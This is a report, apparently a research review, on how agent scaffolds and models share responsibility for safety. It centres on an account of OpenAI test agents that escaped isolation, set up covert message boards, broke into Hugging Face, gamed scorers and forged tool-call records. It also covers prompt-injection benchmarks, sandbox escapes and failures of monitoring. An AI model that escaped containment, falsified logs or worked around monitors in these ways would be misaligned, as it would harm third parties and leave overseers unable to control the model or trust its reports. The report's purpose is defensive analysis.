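Plugin4Shell shows why independent observation matters. A record that copied the plugin's pin would have listed the reviewed version even when different code was running, whereas a fingerprint calculated from the installed files would have revealed the mismatch. The recording software would then be part of the trusted computing base, at least for any investigation that relied on its records.

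One practical obstacle is that vendors may regard the design of their scaffolds as a trade secret. Gertler and colleagues respond that a public record can leave out source code and private prompts if authorised investigators can obtain them. They expect adoption to come mainly from benchmark leaderboards and large institutional buyers, which can make the record a condition of listing or purchase.

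The definition of a material change may also need refining. Read broadly, it covers every edit to a project's notes for agents, which could make the few dangerous changes hard to find among hundreds of harmless ones. Strictly limiting which parts may change would help, because investigators could start with edits to any other part.

### What the law requires

Gertler and colleagues found no law that requires a common record of this kind. The European Union's AI Act comes closest among the laws they discuss. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, including how the components fit together, how the provider tested the system and which changes the provider planned in advance. Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime.

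These duties can apply to a scaffold that is part of a high-risk system. They could cover a scaffold that screens job applicants, for example, but usually not an ordinary coding agent. The Act does not specify how to apply the duties when a scaffold changes independently of its model. A provider could document the planned changes properly and still have no record of a permission that an agent widened during a run.

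The American state laws are less direct. Gertler and colleagues say that California's SB 53 sets transparency or reporting duties for the systems and companies it covers, but not for every agent. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

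All three laws focus on the developers of the most advanced models, and their main duties do not single out the scaffold. The laws could still cover a scaffold if the developer's safety framework includes it, if its failure leads to a reportable incident or, in Illinois, if auditors examine it. A small plugin developer, or a company that loosens the settings on an agent it bought, can also change a scaffold after review, but the laws probably would not cover either of them.

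Some other laws apply only to certain uses of a system. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to document certain automated systems that materially influence consequential decisions about people. As with the EU's high-risk rules, the law might cover a scaffold in one deployment and not in another.

### Recommendations from the United Nations University report

In a July 2026 report for the United Nations University, Liu argues that most government and international rules on AI do not mention the scaffold and usually refer to a model or a whole "AI system". An institution that approves either may therefore also be approving a scaffold configuration that nobody has specified. The report's 13 recommendations are Liu's own views and not necessarily the university's policy.

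Liu's most relevant recommendation is to approve the model, the scaffold configuration and the application that people use separately, so that approval of a model would no longer automatically cover whatever tools and permissions surround it. Liu also recommends documenting each deployed agent's tools, permissions, memory, sandbox and choice of model, so that investigators can later reconstruct the conditions under which it acted.

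Liu proposes treating third-party plugins, skills and tool servers like other parts of a software supply chain. They would need version numbers, reviews, integrity checks, information about their origin and, where feasible, digital signatures. High-trust deployments would install them only from approved collections and run them in a sandbox. Plugin4Shell shows that the agent also has to verify what it installs, because a version number and a review were already in place and gave no protection.

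Several other recommendations would limit the damage from a change that gets through. Liu wants operators to be able to interrupt an agent's actions, resume them safely and reverse them where possible. Agents would work under least privilege, and high-impact actions would require explicit approval. Buyers would consider an agent's benchmark scores and whether they can inspect, stop and replace it.

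Liu proposes applying these measures according to risk, so an agent that only reads internal documents would need less scrutiny than one that can change a database. The proposal to approve scaffold configurations separately leaves open how large a change must be to need new approval. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent fixes such as the one for Plugin4Shell. A workable rule might let an operator install a security fix immediately and review it afterwards, but require approval before any change that gives an agent more authority or weakens a check on its work.

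## What failed when OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face?

The July 2026 incident that Gertler and colleagues cite began as a routine test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker had planted an instruction. With live systems breached and no outside attacker involved, the case is closer to the situations AI control is designed for than the flaws researchers had demonstrated in coding agents were.

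Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on August 26: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions.

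Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the outside study to the period from July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the official start, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from July 7 or later. The account of the earlier warnings and the staff's response therefore comes from OpenAI.

### The test environment

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model could do before deciding which safeguards it needs. OpenAI therefore switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents also ran without the products' system prompts and automatic reviews of risky actions.

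Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment on a shared computer, with no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal copy of JFrog Artifactory, a commercial service that fetches packages from the internet and stores them. Many tests and training runs shared one Artifactory login, and the service did not hide one user's activity from another.

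About 95% of the agents that METR linked to the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already commercially available. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, some for days.

### From the first message to the break-in

The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task saved a note to Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. The shared login let them write files, so they didn't need a security flaw. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using these notes as a message board, and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

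On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on July 4, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable. While restoring it, responders discovered that agents had administrator rights. The responders took the service offline, built a new copy, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

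By the end of July 8, agents had found another route to the internet and another way to leave messages, using folder names. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed in a public dataset. It shared them on the board.

The agents used exposed logins and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems on July 11. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of one system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

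Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about a different ExploitGym run led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on July 21.

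### Which boundaries failed?

The principles in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* can be applied to each stage of OpenAI's timeline:

| Date | Boundary that failed | Main principle broken |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents meant to work separately could write to and read from the same service | Secure information flow |
| May 26 | Artifactory reached the internet for agents that were not allowed online | Complete mediation |
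| June 26 | Artifactory gave administrator rights to an ordinary login | Tamper resistance |
| July 8 | The rebuilt service still let agents leave text for one another | Secure information flow |
| July 9 | Network rules stopped an agent's direct request, but the same agent got online through Artifactory | Complete mediation |
| July 11–13 | Access to one of Hugging Face's data-processing workers led to many other systems | Least privilege |
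| July 19 | Access to the computer that ran Artifactory led to OpenAI's wider cloud systems | Least privilege |

The mediation failure was clearest on July 9. An agent had broken out of its container and gained full control of the virtual machine the container ran in. OpenAI's network rules blocked its attempt to reach the internet directly, so it went through Artifactory, which had internet access. Coding agents had a similar flaw when their sandboxes blocked an action but let them do it through Docker. A ban on internet access has to cover every service that can fetch things for an agent.

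Keeping agents separate is equally demanding because it requires controlling every place where one agent can write and another can read. METR notes that the minimum permissions needed to install packages also let agents create folders. Removing the shared login therefore did not stop them from communicating through folder names. Giving each agent its own copy of the service would have removed this channel, as would a read-only store of approved packages. A read-only store is less convenient because someone has to decide in advance which packages agents may need.

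Excess privilege made the later stages worse. On July 19, agents took control of the computer running Artifactory, found credentials for other parts of OpenAI's cloud, and used them to read 956 stored secrets. A package service probably didn't need access to so many other systems. Hugging Face had a similar weakness, because credentials from a dataset-processing worker helped the agents take over other servers.

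Artifactory was also part of the trusted computing base for the tests. Starting on July 9, agents replaced a trusted program in its store with their own version under the same name. Any test that requested the program, including tests in other containers, could have received the altered version. OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran it.

Better permissions would not have prevented every step, because several depended on previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. An operator can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, but it can limit what an attacker gains by using one. The original message board in May involved no such flaw, since OpenAI had given a shared place to write to agents that were supposed to be separate.

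### The models' part in the incident

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned and attributes it to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that training had rewarded some of the same behaviour.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied the answer and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its tool could not set one. The agent gained full control of its environment, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

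Persistence gave the agents more time to look for such shortcuts. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had little left to try except cheating. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

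Other agents then supplied new goals. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed work on to others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% joined in. Some gave up the chance to complete their own task so that the group could learn from an experiment.

These messages reached each agent as text from an outside service, so following them resembled prompt injection, except that the senders were other agents in the same tests. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which taught the models that working with other agents is useful. But agents joined mainly to get information about the scoring system or access to it, rather than because other agents told them to. METR used a model to classify the reasoning of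 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted this information or access, while 25 cited an assignment and 21 cited helping others. METR did not check these classifications closely.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR found that learning how the scorer worked was usually the more important motive. Within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target programs. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting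 the flags they already had.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, but none of them did.

The combination may not be as rare as OpenAI says. Agents had sent messages and reached the internet in May, during training unrelated to ExploitGym. Broken tasks, long runs and shared services are all common in agent work. OpenAI argues more convincingly that its products do not run models this way, and it reports that such break-ins can be more than a hundred times rarer under its production scaffold.

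### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had focused them on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests. On July 20, a day after the final alert, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a separate problem with a model trained for long tasks, which had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring that follows a whole course of actions instead of judging each one alone. The next day, OpenAI said it had deliberately left off the safeguards described there during ExploitGym because the test was meant to measure hacking ability.

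This is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks hacking, since the filter would lower the score. It is a weaker reason to turn off a monitor that only alerts staff, since the monitor can let the agent attack its assigned target and still warn people if it attacks anything else. OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to training and evaluations of its most advanced models.

OpenAI says that the system it had in place by late August would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The transcripts make this plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and METR found no attempt to falsify their reasoning. But OpenAI tested this claim after studying the behaviour it wanted to catch, and it doesn't report a false alarm rate. Hacking tests involve a lot of reasoning about attacks, so a monitor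 has to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from one on OpenAI's own systems.

A warning a day or so before the breach might also have come too late to prevent all the damage. On July 9, agents had already taken over a customer's program running on the servers of Modal, a cloud company. They did not compromise Modal's own platform, but they used the program as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

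### Could the agents alter the record?

Many of the agents tried to falsify evidence of what they had done. Their written reasoning shows that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, but both OpenAI and METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

Some agents edited log files inside their containers, but this did not change the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Other agents broke out of their containers and interfered with the software that carried out tool calls. They could then appear to run one command while running another, or receive a false result. METR found false tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those it studied.

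OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may mean that no agent rewrote an existing entry, and METR found no successful case of that either. But even an append-only log could have recorded the false calls.

The false entries were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned another. The transcripts also showed the agents preparing the deception, so a monitor that read everything would have had a good chance of noticing. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

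The log was weak evidence because it came from the software that ran the tool calls, which any agent that escaped its container could reach. It needed the kind of independent observation that Gertler and colleagues recommend. For example, if an agent claimed to have created a file, a check from outside the virtual machine could show whether the file existed.

The record also had gaps. Containers sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcripts, and some transcripts seem to have ended early. METR estimates that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to remove evidence of cheating, but METR saw no sign that any succeeded before July 13.

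The transcripts were also hard to review. Many ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. These agents' first search for deception missed the false tool calls. In another case, one of the agents under investigation had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies by its analysis agents, but it was not confident that it would have caught them. Even a complete log gives limited protection if investigators can't practically read it without a model that may share the faults of the agents they are investigating.

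The secrets that agents read on July 19 also included credentials for the sensors in OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring system. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring system. An attacker might try to do so, which is why a monitor's own accounts need to be inaccessible to the systems being monitored.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to act before July 11. Staff had seen the message board in May and again on June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or its significance when staff repaired the service.

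OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. A likely reason is that network scans look normal in a test that asks agents to hack. If so, the staff needed a rule that distinguished the assigned targets from everything else. Any attempt to enter OpenAI's own systems could then have stopped the run, whatever the agent's goal.

In early July, OpenAI treated the problem as a flaw in one service. Blocking the known flaw was necessary, and OpenAI promptly reported it to Artifactory's developer. But the agents still had the same kinds of task, a shared service and a reason to look for another way out. Some had also been trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. Before restarting, OpenAI would have needed to ask why the agents had attacked the service, as well as how.

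OpenAI's published timeline lists no alert between July 5 and July 19, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, but it came at 12:03 UTC and responders didn't begin stopping the active runs until 17:37. That delay mattered because the agents worked fast. In those five and a half hours, they read the stored secrets, took control of the machine underneath Artifactory and created another administrator account.

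### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first measures were strict enough to slow down research, as it acknowledged at the time. On July 20, it blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the research environment the agents had used. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. By July 25, it had stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it.

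OpenAI's longer-term changes address the boundaries that failed. OpenAI now requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider group of servers. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, although some can use stored copies of web content. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that agents share, and preventing jobs from changing their own network limits. The changes are meant to keep the other layers working if one fails, though that may be harder against stronger models.

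OpenAI aims to monitor every job in which a model can use tools. The system analyzes reasoning, individual actions and longer sequences of activity, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after something concerning appears. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on June 27, when the test continued because nobody had judged a stop necessary.

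OpenAI is also building tools to stop whole groups of tests at once, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. It plans to define who can pause a run and who must be told about an incident. It is expanding its models' training against cheating and unauthorised access, and training agents to resist messages from unverified channels. The newsletter thezvi quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. It also reported that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs were on hold until better safeguards were in place.

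Several of these changes were still under way when OpenAI described them in August, and METR's investigation did not cover them. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), METR reported in October that it had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

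## How much of the safety comes from the scaffold, and how much from the model?

The OpenAI incident combined a looser scaffold than the company uses in its products with a model whose training had sometimes rewarded breaking out. Both differed from normal use, so we can't tell from the incident which mattered more. In several 2026 experiments that changed one and held the other fixed, either change could alter the rate of harmful actions by a large factor. But a strict scaffold and a well-behaved model often prevent the same harm, so these results don't support a claim such as "70% of the safety comes from the scaffold".

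### What scaffolds offer, and what is on by default

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 scaffolds for coding agents and then tested six of them. The survey looked for ten mechanisms in each scaffold, such as network isolation, a read-only mode and lists of forbidden commands. Three language models and two researchers independently rated all 400 combinations of scaffold and mechanism, using documentation and any available source code.

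The raters confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 cases and was absent in 83. In the other 112, the evidence was missing or contradictory. They could not settle 53% of the cases for closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones. They also could not determine whether any of the 13 closed-source scaffolds filters out planted instructions.

About half of the confirmed mechanisms (109 of 205) were opt-in, so a user has to turn them on. That count overstates how many protections are off by default, because one of the ten kinds of mechanism, auto-approve, removes protection by letting actions run without confirmation. Auto-approve was opt-in, the safer default, in 26 of the 30 scaffolds that had it. Without it, 83 of 175 mechanisms (47%) were opt-in. Defaults varied by mechanism. Read-only mode was opt-in in 30 of 31 scaffolds, while logging was on by default in 20 of 22.

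### One model in six scaffolds

Zhu and colleagues chose to test six open-source scaffolds in which they could confirm nearly all the mechanisms, so the sample is probably better protected than most scaffolds. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks.

The user's request was always legitimate, but the researchers had planted misleading material in the project's files, tools or outside services. In one task, a maintenance guide presented deleting waiting jobs as a necessary repair step. The agent could always finish its work without doing harm.

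After each run, programs checked whether the agent had done the requested work and whether specific harmful effects had occurred, such as a secret arriving at an outside server. The attack success rate here is the share of those effects that occurred, so a single run can count several times. Task success is the share of checks on the requested work that the agent passed. The study had 2,500 runs, ten for each combination of task, scaffold and setting.

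| Protection | Scaffolds compared | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Task success without it | Task success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of approval requests (auto-approve off) | 6 | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
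| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limits on outside tools | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

The protections can't be ranked from the table, because each was tested on its own set of two to four tasks. Read-only mode cut attack success by only 7.5 points, but attacks on its tasks rarely succeeded even without it.

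How much a protection lowers task success depends on whether the requested work needs what it blocks. Network isolation lowered task success by 24.5 points, and 161 of the 162 lost checks required a network connection. In one task, the agent had to install a package from an online registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Cutting off the network stopped both. Letting the agent reach only a package service would make the installation possible again, but OpenAI's agents got online through such a service.

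A protection can also improve the agents' work. With a list of forbidden commands, the agents passed 29 more checks on the requested task. In 15 of those cases, the list stopped the agent from copying a secret signing key into its report, which would have spoiled the report.

### What the averages hide

In the auto-approve tests, a second model reviewed the scaffold's approval requests in place of a person when auto-approve was off. People might do worse, as Anthropic's experiment with human testers suggests. Five of the six harmful effects in these tests came from one task, so the overall figures depend heavily on it.

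The scaffolds also gave very different results, even with the same model, tasks and reviewer:

| Scaffold | Attack success with review | Task success with review | Attack success with auto-approve | Task success with auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 66.9% | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 96.9% |
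| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 60.8% | 86.7% | 93.1% |
| Qwen Code | 0.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 94.6% |

Review stopped almost every attack in the last three scaffolds. It also stopped much of the legitimate work in Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, but Gemini CLI's task success fell by only about two points. The results probably vary so widely because the scaffolds send different actions for review. The setting tested in Codex CLI allowed approval requests but did not require one for every action.

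Codex CLI did badly here but well when the protection limited where the agent could change files. That limit cut the success rate of attacks on it from 100% to zero, while the rate for Claude Code stayed at 97.5% with or without its own version of the limit. The attacks used helper programs to change files outside the permitted folders. Codex CLI's limit probably worked because its sandbox confines the commands an agent runs as well as its file tools. A scaffold's safety can therefore vary with the type of protection, even when the model is fixed.

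A list of allowed commands prevented only half of the harmful effects. In one run, Qwen Code blocked an unauthorised program, so the agent started it through another program that was on the list. In another run of the same task, the agent finished all the work without the unauthorised program. The first run shows a familiar failure of complete mediation, and the agent found the way around the list during an ordinary task.

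GLM-5.2's low resistance is useful for AI control. With auto-approve on, 95.6% of the harmful effects occurred, so nearly all the prevention in the reviewed runs came from the review process. But the model was mostly following planted directions, so the 0.8% under network isolation isn't an upper limit on what a misaligned model could achieve. A more resistant model would have left the scaffold less to prevent, but a test with one model can't show how much less.

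### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises computers outside its assigned target while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, a production scaffold and system prompt could reduce this rate by more than a factor of 100 compared with the lighter, generic system prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

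OpenAI's accounts differ on which product's scaffold produced this result. One passage of the technical report names ChatGPT, and a later one names Codex. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, names only ChatGPT. Codex is a coding agent and ChatGPT is a general assistant, so their tools and permission rules may differ. OpenAI may have tested both, or one of the passages may be wrong.

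OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates. Falls from 50% to 0.5% and from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold, but the first would leave far more break-ins. "Can fall" also suggests that the figure is the best of several results, not necessarily the average. Gertler and colleagues caution that the finding is specific to this evaluation and does not establish a general multiplier for safety.

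The experiment also changed the software and the system prompt together. Both belong to the scaffold, but Codex's system prompt only encourages the model to stay within bounds. If most of the reduction came from the prompt, the reduction could be smaller with a model that ignores the prompt, or after a scaffold drops the prompt during compaction. OpenAI has not separated the two effects, so the result is weak evidence of how well the production scaffold would contain a model that was trying to cause harm.

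OpenAI also tested its auto-review system on records of the incident. In Codex, this system sends tool calls that need elevated permissions to a second model before they run. If the second model classifies an action as risky, the system blocks it or prompts the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

This is encouraging, but a replay can't show how the agents would have reacted to being stopped. They might have given up or looked for another route, as one did on July 9. The reviewer sees only calls that need elevated permissions, and the agents' first message board needed none. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged, which would affect whether anyone could leave it on during a hacking test.

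Auto-review's contribution to safety is hard to attribute to either the scaffold or the model. Auto-review is part of the scaffold because it stands between the agent and the world, but a model makes its judgements. An operator could improve it without touching the agent's own model, either by changing which calls the scaffold sends to it or by replacing the reviewing model.

### Three versions of Mythos

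Other tests vary the model. Anthropic put several of its models in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

The sandbox was weak by design. If it had blocked every attempt, all three models would have scored zero, and Anthropic would have learned nothing about their restraint. The 3.1% isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 would escape a sound sandbox. But the difference between the two Mythos models would matter a great deal to an operator with a flawed one.

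Some of the improvement may also come from the model behaving better when it suspects it is being tested, in which case it might not behave as well elsewhere. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A sandbox can also have unintentional flaws. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1, the version in between, exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The incident required both a flaw in the sandbox and a model that would exploit it, so fixing either would have prevented it.

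Product names can make such comparisons confusing. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Those safeguards also change between releases. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Comparing two Fable releases could therefore mix a change in the model with a change in the software around it.

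### Six models in OpenClaw

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in OpenClaw, the platform involved in Summer Yue's email incident. The tests used 47 attacks, including hidden instructions in documents, disguised commands and attempts to read files outside the agent's folder. The defence rate is the share of attacks that failed.

They then repeated the tests with an added approval layer. It compares each tool call with lists of safe and dangerous patterns, looks for signs of harmful intent, and holds anything of medium risk or above for a person to approve. The last column here compares the number of additional attacks stopped with the number that had got through before:

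| Model | Defence rate in OpenClaw alone | With the approval layer | Additional attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 of 39 |

The choice of model changed the result by 66 points. The approval layer added at most 17 points, and almost none for DeepSeek. The often-quoted 91.5% applies only to the best model.

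That figure also measures only what the layer intercepted, not what a person would have approved, because Shan and colleagues leave tests with human operators to future work.

The pattern in the last column is odd because a filter that stopped four attacks with Claude should have stopped most of the same attacks with DeepSeek, unless the two models wrote very different commands. Some of the extra protection may instead come from a model behaving differently the second time, which Shan and colleagues note GPT-5.3 Codex did with one attack. With only 47 attacks, small improvements such as one extra success could easily be chance.

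The results for sandbox escapes show how much the surrounding set-up matters. Across the six models, the average defence rate against three attempts to read files outside a designated folder was 17%, and even Claude stopped only one of the three. That folder was the only "sandbox" in these tests. In the runs without the approval layer, the test software logged commands that reached outside it but did not block them. The models had to recognise the boundary and stay within it, and a request to read an ordinary system file doesn't look harmful. The paper recommends a container or virtual machine, which would enforce the boundary for all six models.

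The gap between models is large partly because the scaffold was weak and OpenClaw left most of the protection to the model. If the platform had enforced more boundaries itself, the six models would probably have produced more similar results.

### The UK institute's replay

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) cites Anthropic's account that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub. The test ran with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled. The institute says no harm resulted. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports unauthorised action in about one test in five.

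To check whether the model had attacked because it thought the project was part of the test, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

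The scaffold had supplied the relevant fact, and the model could judge the action correctly when asked, but neither prevented the attack. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that a production scaffold and system prompt can greatly reduce misconduct, because telling a model who its target is differs from instructing it to leave other people's systems alone, and OpenAI also changed the software. The replay shows that context that should make a model more careful may have no effect on its actions. A scaffold that prevented the agent from posting to outside sites would have stopped the attack whatever the model believed about its target.

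Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, so the choice of model mattered too. But they also said more often that they were being tested. As with Mythos 5.2, this makes it unclear whether the lower attack rate would hold outside a test.

### Why no fixed share exists

Suppose an operator wants to know how much of a deployment's safety comes from its scaffold. The operator runs two models in two scaffolds, on the same tasks, and records how often each combination causes harm. These numbers are invented:

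| | Loose scaffold | Strict scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 2% |
| Model B | 4% | 1% |

Moving from model A in the loose scaffold to model B in the strict one cuts the rate from 40% to 1%, but the scaffold's share of that improvement depends on which change the operator makes first. If the scaffold changes first, the rate falls to 2%, so the scaffold accounts for 38 of the 39 percentage points, or 97%, and the model for one. If the model changes first, the rate falls to 4%, so the model accounts for 36 points and the scaffold for three, or 8%.

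The reason is that the two changes mostly prevent the same harm. Imagine 100 runs, of which 40 cause harm with model A in the loose scaffold. To keep the example simple, assume that neither change causes harm in a run that was safe before. The 40 runs then divide up as follows:

| What would prevent the harm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Either the better model or the strict scaffold | 35 |
| Only the strict scaffold | 3 |
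| Only the better model | 1 |
| Neither | 1 |

Whichever change is counted first gets credit for the 35 runs that either could have prevented. Nothing in the experiment determines the order, so the credit depends on the order the analyst chooses.

A common way to avoid that choice is to average over both orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. This average credits the scaffold with 20.5 points and the model with 18.5. The method is consistent, but its result doesn't match any decision the operator faces, because the strict scaffold would add 3 points for an operator who already uses model B and 38 for one who uses model A. The average would also change if the operator compared different models or scaffolds.

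We can do the same calculation with real numbers from the OpenClaw results. DeepSeek without the approval layer let 39 attacks through, and Claude with the layer let four through, an improvement of 35. The layer accounts for one of those 35 if it is added before the switch to Claude, and four if it is added after. The model accounts for most of the improvement in either order. But the approval layer was weak and the platform had few barriers of its own, so a stronger scaffold could reverse this result.

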